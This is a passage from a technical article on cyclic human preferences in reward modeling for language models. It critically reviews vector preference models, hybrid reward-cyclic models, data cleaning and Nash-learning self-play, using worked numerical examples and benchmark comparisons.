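| Wang, Zhang and Choi | Llama-3.1-8B | Triads, MT-Bench | Order-dependent choices are ties | 21.8–23.4% |
| Wang, Zhang and Choi | Llama-3.1-8B | Triads, MT-Bench | Probabilities averaged over orders, so ties are rare | 2.3–4.0% |
| Wang, Zhang and Choi | GPT-4o | Triads, Nectar | Probabilities averaged over orders, so ties are rare | 2.0% |
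| Tripathi and colleagues | Llama-3-8B | Samples, UltraFeedback | Any failure to prefer A to C counts | 10.8% |
| Tripathi and colleagues | Llama-3-70B | Samples, UltraFeedback | Any failure to prefer A to C counts | 7.6% |

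## Can a model represent cyclic preferences?

Models that can reproduce a cycle give each response a vector instead of a single score, and compute the log-odds that one response beats another from their vectors. The function that combines the vectors must change sign when the responses are swapped, so that if A beats B 70% of the time, B beats A 30% of the time. Subtracting one score from another has this property, but so do functions that allow cycles.

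### Three vectors on a circle

With two numbers per response, the simplest function of this kind is

s(A, B) = a₁b₂ − a₂b₁

P(A preferred to B) = σ(s(A, B))

Geometrically, s(A, B) is the product of the two vectors' lengths and the sine of the angle from A's vector to B's. Suppose A, B and C have vectors of length 1 pointing at 0°, 120° and 240°, which are (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). The angle from each vector to the next is 120°, whose sine is 0.87, so

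s(A, B) = s(B, C) = s(C, A) = 0.87

Since σ(0.87) is about 0.70, A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each about 70% of the time. The Bradley-Terry model predicted 50% for every pair in this same cycle.

The Bradley-Terry model is the special case in which every response's second number is 1, because s(A, B) is then a₁ − b₁. All the vectors then point into the same half of the plane, so they cannot go all the way around the circle.

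### Ratings for games

Researchers first developed this idea to predict the results of games. In the blade-chest model, which Chen and Joachims proposed in 2016, each player has one vector for attack (the blade) and one for defence (the chest). One version of the model computes

s(A, B) = blade_A · chest_B − blade_B · chest_A

where the dot means multiplying corresponding numbers and adding up the results. If each blade and each chest is a single number, this is the formula above. With longer vectors, as *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* shows, the result is a sum of such terms, each with its own plane and its own angles.

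Multidimensional Elo, which Balduzzi and colleagues introduced in 2018, keeps an ordinary rating for each player and adds a term of the same kind for cycles:

s(A, B) = r_A − r_B + (a₁b₂ − a₂b₁)

Vector models can also be useful when there are no cycles. Bertrand, Czarnecki and Gidel (2023) found that many real games are transitive but not additive. The players have a consistent order, but the win rates do not follow from the differences between scores when each player has only one. Their alternative to Elo gives each player two numbers, which they interpret as skill and consistency.

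Rearranging the two-number formula shows how this can work:

s(A, B) = a₂b₂ · (a₁/a₂ − b₁/b₂)

If the second number in every vector is positive, the response with the higher ratio wins more often in each pair, so there are no cycles. But the factor a₂b₂ scales the difference in ratio, so the same difference can affect the win rate more in some pairs than in others. Suppose A, B and C have the vectors (2, 1), (1, 1) and (0, 0.25), so that their ratios are 2, 1 and 0. A beats B 73% of the time, B beats C 56% of the time, and A beats C 62% of the time. The Bradley-Terry model would predict 78% for the third rate from the first two. C might be a long technical answer that raters find hard to judge, so that each response wins close to half the time in any comparison with it. A vector model can therefore predict choices better than Bradley-Terry even when the data contain no cycles.

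### Splitting preferences into a ranking and a cycle

The vectors do not directly show how much of a set of preferences is cyclic. The earlier split of log-odds into a ranking part and a cyclic part does. It is known as the combinatorial Hodge decomposition, and an invented example shows how to calculate it:

| Comparison | Choice rate | Log-odds | Ranking part | Cyclic part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
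| A over B | 80% | 1.4 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| B over C | 69% | 0.8 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| C over A | 62% | 0.5 | −0.4 | 0.9 |

The log-odds around the circle add up to 2.7, but they would add up to zero if scores explained them completely. Dividing 2.7 equally among the three comparisons gives the cyclic part, 0.9, and subtracting this from each log-odds leaves the ranking part.

The ranking part comes from scores of 0.3 for A, −0.2 for B and −0.1 for C. Each score is the sum of that response's log-odds against the others, divided by the number of responses. For A, this is (1.4 − 0.5)/3 = 0.3. C scores higher than B, even though B beats C 69% of the time, because B loses heavily to A.

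The two parts are orthogonal, so their sums of squares add up to the sum of squares of the original log-odds. The ranking part contributes 0.42 and the cyclic part 2.43, which is 85% of the total.

Ordinary Bradley-Terry training does not recover the ranking part exactly. Okahara and colleagues point out that with win-loss data, the logistic function distorts the fitted scores even if every pair has the same number of comparisons. In this example, the best Bradley-Terry fit puts A 0.39 above B instead of 0.5.

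Calculating the cyclic part requires log-odds for every pair. Okahara and colleagues note that the log-odds for pairs that nobody compared cannot be identified from the data, and that any estimate for them is an extrapolation from the model. If each prompt has only one compared pair, a reward model would have to extrapolate from other prompts.

### Looking for a few real cycles

With more than three responses, some cyclic triads are combinations of others, so different sets of triads can add up to the same cyclic part. Singh and Davidov assume that most possible cycles are absent, so they look for the combination with the fewest triads.

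Their method estimates the cyclic part of every comparison and marks the comparisons where it differs significantly from zero. It first adds triads in which all three comparisons are marked, then those with two marks and those with one, and stops when the model passes a test of fit. A refined version then removes triads that contribute too little.

In simulations with 20 items, 30 comparisons per pair and two real cycles, this sparse method had large advantages. The error below is the total squared error over all 190 pairs:

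| Model | Error in estimated preferences | Pairs with the wrong winner, out of 190 |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking only | 6.6 | 3.8 |
| Ranking and a few cycles | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Every pair estimated separately | 6.3 | 8.1 |

Estimating every pair separately allows any cycle, but in simulations it got more winners wrong than ignoring cycles did, because it also fits the noise in each pair. However, the simulated data contained only a few cycles, as Singh and Davidov's method assumes. They only outline how the method would extend to choices between two options.

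They also applied it to expected goals in the 2022–23 season of English football's Premier League. A ranking alone fitted poorly (p < 0.001), and the method selected three cycles. In one, Aston Villa had the advantage over Brighton, Brighton over West Ham, and West Ham over Aston Villa. But 20 teams form 1,140 triads, and each pair of teams played only twice. LASSO, a standard method for selecting a few variables, selected no cycles. The evidence that a ranking is not enough is therefore stronger than the evidence for these three cycles.

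Okahara and colleagues use a Bayesian model whose prior shrinks most of the cyclic part towards zero but leaves cycles that the data strongly support. The same model can therefore fit both transitive and intransitive data. It can also include known features of a pair to explain part of a cycle.

Okahara and colleagues' main example is a record of 10,693 fights among ten canaries in 1936 and 1937. Dominance among the birds was clearly cyclic. The estimated cyclic share was 43%, and no posterior sample allowed a consistent ranking. Males usually dominated females, but females tended to dominate their own mates in the breeding season. Sex and mating explained 82% of the ranking part but only 34% of the cyclic part. Okahara and colleagues caution that their model pools all the fights even though dominance changed during the year, so some of the unexplained part may reflect these changes.

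Such conclusions require many comparisons per pair. A second dataset has 503 interactions among nine guanacos, or about 14 per pair, compared with about 240 for the canaries. The model estimated a 63% probability that the guanacos had a consistent ranking, which is too uncertain to settle the question. Most preference datasets have far fewer comparisons per pair than the guanaco dataset.

### The General Preference Model

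*Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* applies the vector idea to language models. Its General Preference Model (GPM) takes a prompt and one response, and turns the language model's final internal state into a vector with an even number of entries. To compare two responses, it rotates each pair of entries in the first vector by 90° and takes the inner product with the second vector. When the vectors have two entries, the rotation turns (a₁, a₂) into (−a₂, a₁), and the inner product with (b₁, b₂) is a₁b₂ − a₂b₁, as before.

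The model scales every vector to length 1, and a separate component uses the prompt to set the weight of each plane. With enough entries in each vector, the formula can represent any table of log-odds. For an even number of responses, each vector needs at most as many entries as there are responses.

Other general preference models take both responses as input together. They can also represent cycles, but they have to process every pair, and their output may depend on which response comes first. For 100 responses, there are 4,950 pairs to process, even if each pair is processed in only one order. The GPM processes each of the 100 responses once and then needs only simple arithmetic for each pair. Swapping the responses always reverses the sign of its score, so the comparison itself has no position bias.

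### Cycles made by switching the criterion

The paper tested whether the GPM could learn cycles using four small datasets built from UltraFeedback. The labels form cycles because the quality that decides the winner changes from one pair to the next. The GPM correctly predicted 100% of the labels in all four datasets, while the Bradley-Terry model scored 62.4%, 61.6%, 50.0% and 62.9%.

A single score can satisfy at most two of the three labels in any three-way cycle, so the right benchmark for a Bradley-Terry model on such data is 67%, not 50%. Three of the four results are close to that limit, although the paper says the model does no better than guessing.

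Both models trained for 50 passes over these small datasets, and the test comparisons came from the same dataset, although the paper describes them as different pairs from the training ones. The result confirms that the GPM can fit cycles, as expected from its mathematics. Because the cycles were artificial, the result is no evidence that people's preferences contain them. It is also weak evidence that the model can predict cycles on new prompts. If the data recorded which quality decided each comparison, a model with one ordinary score per quality could fit every label.

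The paper also argues that cycles can occur without changing the criterion, and gives two examples. One has three answers to a question about an arts centre in Mississippi. The paper suggests that some evaluators would prefer A to B because it is more accurate, some would prefer B to C because B describes the right institution, and others would prefer C to A because it is more thorough. It reports no votes for these comparisons, and its own ratings do not support the cycle:

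| Answer | Instruction following | Honesty | Truthfulness | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 5 | 3 | 4 |
| B | 3 | 2 | 5 | 3 |
| C | 5 | 4 | 3 | 5 |

C beats B on three of the four qualities, so the proposed preference for B over C goes against most of the ratings. In the second example, about a school cooking competition, the proposed preference for A over B also goes against three of the four ratings. Both examples are stories about how a cycle could arise.

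### Adding a separate score for overall quality

Three flawed answers might beat one another in a cycle while a fourth, correct answer beats all three. A GPM with only two entries per vector cannot represent this. In the example with angles of 120°, the three vectors add up to zero, so a fourth response's scores against them also add up to zero and cannot all be positive, as they would need to be for it to beat all three.

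*Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* therefore adds an ordinary reward to the GPM's score:

s(A, B) = r_A − r_B + GPM score of A against B

The GPM score is bounded, so a response with a high enough reward beats every response in the cycle. The formula has the same form as multidimensional Elo, but a language model computes the numbers from the text. The paper calls the result the Hybrid Reward-Cyclic (HRC) model.

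If only the winner of each comparison around the cycle matters, four entries are enough for a GPM to combine a cycle of any length with a response that beats all its members. The paper's own construction shows this, using two entries to place the responses around a circle and the other two to let one response beat them all. The paper claims to prove that no fixed number of entries is enough for every possible cycle, but its proof chooses the cycle's vectors in advance. The separate reward may make such preferences easier to learn, but it isn't the only way to represent them.

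In a test on artificial data of this kind, HRC learned faster than a four-entry GPM and reached a higher final accuracy. Both models first learned which response beat the other three, then learned the cycle. The two-entry GPM failed to learn the cycle.

HRC separates the ranking from the cycle less cleanly than its formula suggests. The GPM part would be purely cyclic if its vectors averaged zero, but in a model trained on ordinary preference data, the two-entry vectors averaged about (0.13, −0.51). A response's average GPM score against the others could therefore be as large as 0.53 before scaling, while the maximum for a single comparison is 1. The paper acknowledges that the GPM part probably carries some of the ranking, so the size of that part does not measure how cyclic the preferences are.

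### What remains of the gain on ordinary data?

Both papers trained their models on a public collection of about 80,000 preference pairs, with no artificial cycles, and tested them on RewardBench. The 2026 paper retrained the Bradley-Terry model and the GPM itself and also used RewardBench 2. The table gives average scores, with the better of two versions for HRC:

| Base model and benchmark | Bradley-Terry | GPM, 2 entries | GPM, 4 entries | HRC |
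|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B, RewardBench, original GPM paper | 74.9 | 80.3 | 80.4 | – |
| Gemma-2B, RewardBench, retrained | 79.8 | 81.0 | 80.8 | 82.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, RewardBench, original GPM paper | 90.6 | 91.4 | 91.6 | – |
| Llama-3.1-8B, RewardBench, retrained | 90.5 | 91.1 | 91.1 | 92.0 |
| Gemma-2B, RewardBench 2, retrained | 55.9 | 55.3 | 56.4 | 57.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, RewardBench 2, retrained | 70.1 | 70.1 | 69.7 | 71.0 |

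The original paper's largest gain over Bradley-Terry was 7.4 points, for Gemma-2B with six entries per vector (82.3). With two entries, the gain was originally 5.5 points but only 1.2 after retraining, almost entirely because the retrained Bradley-Terry model scored higher. This may be because the original paper lists a tenfold scaling of the score only for the GPM, whereas the 2026 paper applied it to every model. On RewardBench 2, the GPM was no better than Bradley-Terry overall.

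For Llama, the original paper tried 16 versions of the GPM, varying the number of vector entries, whether vectors were scaled to length 1, and whether the model included the component that weights the planes. The best version scored 91.9, and three scored below Bradley-Terry's 90.6. Choosing the best of 16 by their scores on the same benchmark exaggerates the GPM's advantage.

HRC beat the strongest alternative in all four retrained comparisons, by 0.9 to 1.2 points. That consistency is some evidence of a real benefit, but the gains are small, close to the standard error of roughly one point for a single RewardBench 2 score. Comparisons between models are more precise than that because the models are tested on the same prompts. Removing one component of HRC at a time changed its average by between −1.1 and +0.6 points, and three of the 12 removals improved it.

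The paper presents HRC's results on the Ties subset as evidence that HRC handles equally good answers better than Bradley-Terry does. HRC scored 39.2 to Bradley-Terry's 37.3 with Gemma, and 74.5 to 73.5 with Llama. The subset is so small that these differences amount to two prompts with Gemma and one with Llama.

Even a reliable gain on these benchmarks would not show that representing cycles helps, because neither benchmark contains cycles and a single score per response could, in principle, get every item right. Any advantage of the vector models must therefore come from what they learn more easily during training. They might fit preferences that are transitive but not additive, or the extra outputs and prompt-dependent weights might make training work better.

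A simple control could separate these explanations. A two-entry GPM restricted to vectors with a positive second entry could still treat some pairs as harder to judge than others, but it could not represent a cycle. Neither paper includes such a model. If the restricted model did as well as the unrestricted GPM, the gain would not come from representing cycles.

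## Should training follow cyclic preferences or remove them?

A preference model that reproduces a cycle perfectly still doesn't determine which response the language model should give. Developers can treat cycles as labelling errors and clean the data, fit a Bradley-Terry model, which averages them into a ranking, or choose a training goal that doesn't need a ranking.

### Cleaning the data

The best argument for removing cycles is that many of them come from position bias or near-equal responses, so a model trained to follow them would be fitting noise. *ELSPR* filtered an LLM judge's training data on this assumption. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applied it on a much larger scale, collecting 40 million preference pairs from public sources and keeping 26 million to train a series of Bradley-Terry reward models.

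In the first stage, people checked labels with the help of search engines and language models, and LLM judges labelled similar pairs using the checked ones as examples. In the second, reward models from the first stage screened the millions of remaining pairs. The paper acknowledges that human preferences are often intransitive, but argues that after this curation a Bradley-Terry model is a good enough "smooth surrogate" for them. It predicts that cycles will cluster in subjective and controversial prompts, and estimates that about three quarters of the pairs are objective.

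As evidence of consistency, the paper reports how often labels agree with human judgments. LLM judges alone matched the human-verified label on 75% of objective pairs and 63% of subjective ones. When the judges were given human guidance and similar verified examples, these rates rose to 93% and 84%. People agreed with 86% of the labels that the second-stage filter kept and with 92% of those it reversed.

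These figures describe single pairs, and the paper doesn't count cycles among three responses. Higher agreement makes accidental cycles rarer. If the true preferences follow a ranking and each label is independently wrong with probability e, the labels for three responses form a cycle with probability e(1 − e), which is 19% at 75% agreement and 6.5% at 93%. But if people's preferences are cyclic, labels that agree with them perfectly will contain the cycle too.

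The filter breaks every cycle, whether or not the cycle was a mistake. One of its tests keeps a pair only if the label agrees with a reward model trained on human-verified data. That model gives each response a single score, so the pairs that pass cannot form a cycle.

Cleaning the data improved the reward models. After eight rounds of first-stage curation, the average benchmark score was 72.2 with the original data, 79.0 with filtered data and 83.0 when the developers also reversed labels they judged wrong. Filtering without human guidance reached only 74.2. However, Liu and colleagues note that benchmark pairs usually have a clear winner, so these scores provide little evidence about responses that people rank in a cycle. They suggest that the curated data could also train a model that allows cycles, but did not run that comparison. They also warn that their annotation guidelines may not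 fully capture minority preferences.

### Averaging cycles into a ranking

A developer can also leave the cycles in, which keeps every judgment and avoids having to decide which cycles are real. If developers compare all pairs equally often, the Bradley-Terry model ranks responses by their total wins, as the Borda count does in voting theory. It therefore favours responses that do well on average against all the others, which is a reasonable goal.

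Suppose that A beats B 90% of the time, B beats C 60% of the time, and C beats A 60% of the time. A's two win rates add up to 1.3, C's to 1.0 and B's to 0.7, so the order is A, C, B. The best-fitting scores are 0.42, 0 and −0.42. This ranking contradicts the majority in two of the three pairs, because most raters prefer C to A and B to C. A ranks first because it beats B by such a wide margin.

With no KL penalty, a language model trained on these scores always answers A. With a KL penalty weight of β = 0.5 and a reference policy that produces all three answers equally often, it answers A about 62% of the time.

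The weakness of this approach is that the ranking depends on which responses are in the comparison set. If the set contains four near-identical copies of C instead of one, then A, B and every copy of C win half of their comparisons, so all the scores are equal. Adding a fifth copy puts B first, even though raters' preferences between A, B and C have not changed.

### A policy that no other policy beats

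The third option is Nash learning from human feedback, which Munos and colleagues at Google DeepMind introduced in 2023. It trains a model to predict the winner of any comparison, then treats alignment as a game between two language models, each trying to produce the response that people prefer. Write P(π beats π′) for the average chance that a response from policy π is preferred to one from π′. The method looks for the policy that solves

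max over π of min over π′ of P(π beats π′)

The solution is a Nash policy, which no other policy beats more than half the time. Such a policy always exists, even if every response loses to some other response, because a policy can randomise among responses. Practical versions also penalise divergence from a reference policy, as ordinary RLHF does.

In the example, the Nash policy answers C two thirds of the time, and A and B one sixth of the time each. Its win rates against the three fixed answers are

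against A: 1/6 · 0.5 + 1/6 · 0.1 + 2/3 · 0.6 = 0.5

against B: 1/6 · 0.9 + 1/6 · 0.5 + 2/3 · 0.4 = 0.5

against C: 1/6 · 0.4 + 1/6 · 0.6 + 2/3 · 0.5 = 0.5

Any other policy is a mixture of these three answers, so it also wins exactly half the time. In a three-way cycle, each answer's share is proportional to the winning margin between the other two. A beats B by 80 percentage points and the other two margins are 20 points, so C gets four times the share of A or B.

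Voting theorists had already studied this solution under the name maximal lotteries. A lottery over candidates is maximal if, compared with any other lottery, at least as many voters on average prefer its winner as prefer the other lottery's winner. Election results and win rates lead to the same game, so the Nash policy is a maximal lottery over responses. Its practical advantage over averaging is that adding copies of C doesn't change the outcome, because C and its copies together still get two thirds of the probability.

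### Which outcome would a user want?

The Nash policy's guarantee applies to head-to-head comparisons between policies, but a user normally sees only one response. Whether the guarantee helps the user depends on who produced the cyclic preferences.

The example's majorities add up to 210%, so at least a tenth of the raters must have judged in a circle, assuming that the same people judged every pair. The mix with the fewest such raters has 40% who rank the responses A, B, C, another 40% who rank them C, A, B, 10% who rank them B, C, A, and 10% who go in a circle. For this population, the policies compare as follows:

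| Policy | Users who get their first choice | Users who get their last choice | Lowest win rate against another policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always A | 40% | 10% | 40% |
| Always C | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| Nash | 35% | 35% | 50% |

Always answering A gives slightly more users their first choice than the Nash policy does, and far fewer their last choice. The 40% who rank C first do worse, because they get it two thirds of the time under the Nash policy and never under "always A". But the Nash policy answers B one time in six, although nine in ten raters prefer A to B. If B contained a factual error, a developer using the Nash policy would knowingly give some users a wrong answer. A developer whose product competes with others might still choose the Nash policy, since a rival could beat "always A" by always answering C.

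Randomising makes more sense in the Condorcet paradox, where three equally large groups with consistent rankings produce the cycle. Any fixed answer is the first choice of one group and the last choice of another. The Nash policy gives each answer a third of the time, so over many requests no group always gets its last choice. That suits a request for story ideas, where users may also enjoy variety. For a question about medical treatment, two people with the same illness could get different advice by chance.

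Randomising does not match answers to people, though. If a user always prefers C, a model that learned this or asked would serve them better. The same is true of a user whose preferences form a cycle because accuracy matters more in one comparison and clarity in another. Asking which quality matters for the task could remove the cycle.

### When does a Nash policy preserve minority preferences?

*Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (Liu et al., 2025) shows when a Nash policy gives more than one response. If no two responses are exactly tied and the KL penalty is close to zero, the policy settles on a single response if and only if a majority prefers that response to each of the others. Otherwise it mixes at least three responses.

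The Nash policy can therefore settle on a single response even when preferences contain a cycle. In one of the paper's examples, three responses beat one another in a circle, but a fourth beats them all with 51–53% of the vote, so the policy always gives the fourth. The policy can also leave out a response that belongs to the leading cycle. In another example, four responses form a cycle, but the policy gives three of them a third of the time each and never gives the other.

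Liu and colleagues also prove that an overall majority winner becomes unlikely as the number of responses n grows. If m labelers rank the responses using the Luce model from earlier, with weights inside fixed limits, the probability of such a winner shrinks roughly as

n^(1 − m/⌈m/2⌉)

where ⌈m/2⌉ is half of m, rounded up. For three labelers this is 1/√n, so a hundred times as many responses makes a winner about ten times less likely. For an even number of labelers, it is 1/n. The result survives if some labelers have arbitrary rankings, as long as more than half follow the model.

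The paper presents this as good for diversity, but the limit keeps the number of labelers fixed while the number of responses grows. The whole population in this model follows Bradley-Terry probabilities, so a response with a higher weight than all the others beats each of them in the population. With enough labelers, the Nash policy would give only that response. For any fixed set of responses, the variety comes from disagreement within a small panel, which may not match the minority views among users.

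A mixed policy also doesn't necessarily give responses in proportion to people's preferences. If A and B are the only responses, and 60% of people prefer A while 40% prefer B, the Nash policy always answers A. Ordinary RLHF with β = 1 and an evenly split reference policy would answer A 60% of the time and B 40%. RLHF also collapses to a single response as β approaches zero, the case Liu and colleagues analyse, but developers who want variety can keep β higher.

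In one of the paper's examples, the reward-based policy arguably serves the minority better than the Nash policy does. Two labelers rank three responses A, B, C, and three rank them C, A, B. C beats each of the others three votes to two, so the Nash policy always gives C, which two of the five labelers like least. A has the most wins in total, so a Bradley-Terry model ranks it first, and nobody ranks A last. The paper counts this against RLHF because RLHF fails to pick the majority winner, but someone who wanted an answer that everyone could accept would choose A.

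### How self-play approaches a Nash policy

Searching over all possible opponents is impractical, so self-play methods use the language model's own responses as the opposition. In self-play preference optimization (SPPO), the model generates several responses to each prompt, and a preference model estimates w(y), the average chance that response y beats the others. Training then moves the policy towards

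π_new(y) ∝ π_old(y) · e^(η · w(y))

The constant η sets the step size. A response gains probability if it wins more than average against what the model currently produces.

In the example, suppose the model starts by giving A, B and C equally often. Their win rates, counting 50% for each against itself, are 60%, 40% and 50%, so the first update moves towards A, as reward training would. As A becomes more common, C wins more often because it beats A. Once C is the most common, B's win rate rises, and then A's rises again.

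The policy keeps circling, and each exact update with a fixed step size slightly increases the KL divergence between it and the Nash policy. However, the average policy over all rounds approaches the Nash policy. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* proves that with suitably small steps, the average policy's shortfall shrinks as 1/√T over T rounds. To use that average exactly, a developer would have to keep every intermediate model and pick one at random for each response. The paper's experiments instead run three rounds and evaluate the latest model.

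The preference model also limits what self-play can find. A Bradley-Terry model has no cycles, so the Nash policy gives the response with the highest score. This makes self-play with a Bradley-Terry model a useful control, since it keeps the fresh responses and the updates but removes intransitivity.

### Cycles, fresh data or better reward models?

*Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) includes this control. It trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct for three rounds with each type of preference model, itself built on either Gemma-2B or Llama-3.1-8B. The table gives win rates against older GPT-4 models, with a correction for length on AlpacaEval:

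| Preference model | AlpacaEval 2.0, Gemma | AlpacaEval 2.0, Llama | Arena-Hard, Gemma | Arena-Hard, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before self-play) | 33.1% | 33.1% | 29.9% | 29.9% |
| Bradley-Terry | 40.1% | 40.6% | 40.9% | 43.7% |
| General Preference Model | 40.3% | 41.1% | 42.1% | 41.2% |
| Hybrid (HRC) | 43.0% | 40.6% | 43.6% | 44.6% |
| Hybrid with a changing schedule | 44.8% | 41.9% | 46.8% | 44.7% |

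The hybrid with a schedule has the highest score in every column, but the Bradley-Terry model, which cannot represent a cycle, achieves 60–93% of the best gain. The General Preference Model, which can represent cycles, scores higher than Bradley-Terry by 1.2 points or less in three columns and lower by 2.5 points in the fourth. On MT-Bench, it scored lower than Bradley-Terry after three rounds with both base models.

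The schedule is further evidence against crediting cycles. In round t, it multiplies the hybrid's ranking part by 1 + 1/√t and its cyclic part by 1 − 1/√t. The cyclic part has a weight of 0 in the first round, 0.29 in the second and 0.42 in the third, so the best results came from giving it less weight than the ranking part. With the Llama preference model, the opposite schedule, which starts with the cyclic part alone, reached only 38.7% on AlpacaEval.

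The cyclic part is switched off in the first round, but with the Gemma preference model, the hybrid still beat Bradley-Terry by 40.3% to 37.4% on AlpacaEval and by 36.7% to 32.9% on Arena-Hard. Those leads cannot come from following cycles. They may come from a better ranking, or from the schedule doubling the ranking part's scale. Including the cyclic part in that round lowered the AlpacaEval score to 39.7% but raised the Arena-Hard score to 39.3%, so it may have helped on Arena-Hard. Each figure appears to come from a single run.

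The same pattern appeared with a larger model, Gemma-2-9B. Self-play with Bradley-Terry raised its AlpacaEval score from 38.4% to 48.8%, and the scheduled hybrid reached 52.2%.

A better reward model can produce gains of this size without modeling cycles. In *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), Liu and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train the same Llama-3.1-8B model with different Bradley-Terry reward models. The Llama model averaged 33.2 over four benchmarks before reinforcement learning, 31.6 after training with an older 8-billion-parameter reward model, and 40.9 after training with the new one.

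Fresh data also helps when the reward is a single score. *REBEL* (Gao et al., 2024) trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model to summarise Reddit posts and used GPT-4 to compare its summaries with human ones. Ordinary DPO on a fixed set of preferences won 53.7% of comparisons. DPO on the model's own new summaries, labelled by a reward model, won 63.1%, and the REBEL method, which also uses the size of the reward difference, won 70.2%. The second method changed the source of the labels as well as the summaries, so fresh data may not explain all of its 9.4-point gain over ordinary DPO.

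In another experiment, Gao and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on its own responses to a large set of prompts. One round of DPO raised its length-controlled AlpacaEval score from 22.9% to 44.9%. REBEL reached 48.3% after one round, 50.0% after two and 49.7% after three. *REBEL* includes an extension for intransitive preferences, but this experiment used an ordinary scalar reward.

None of these experiments tests what a Nash policy is meant to achieve. AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard each compare a model with one fixed opponent, and the best strategy against a fixed opponent is to exploit its weaknesses. In the earlier example, if the opponent always answered B, a policy that always answered A would win 90% of the time and the Nash policy only 50%. A suitable test would train new opponents to beat each finished model, then compare how often each model loses to its strongest opponent.
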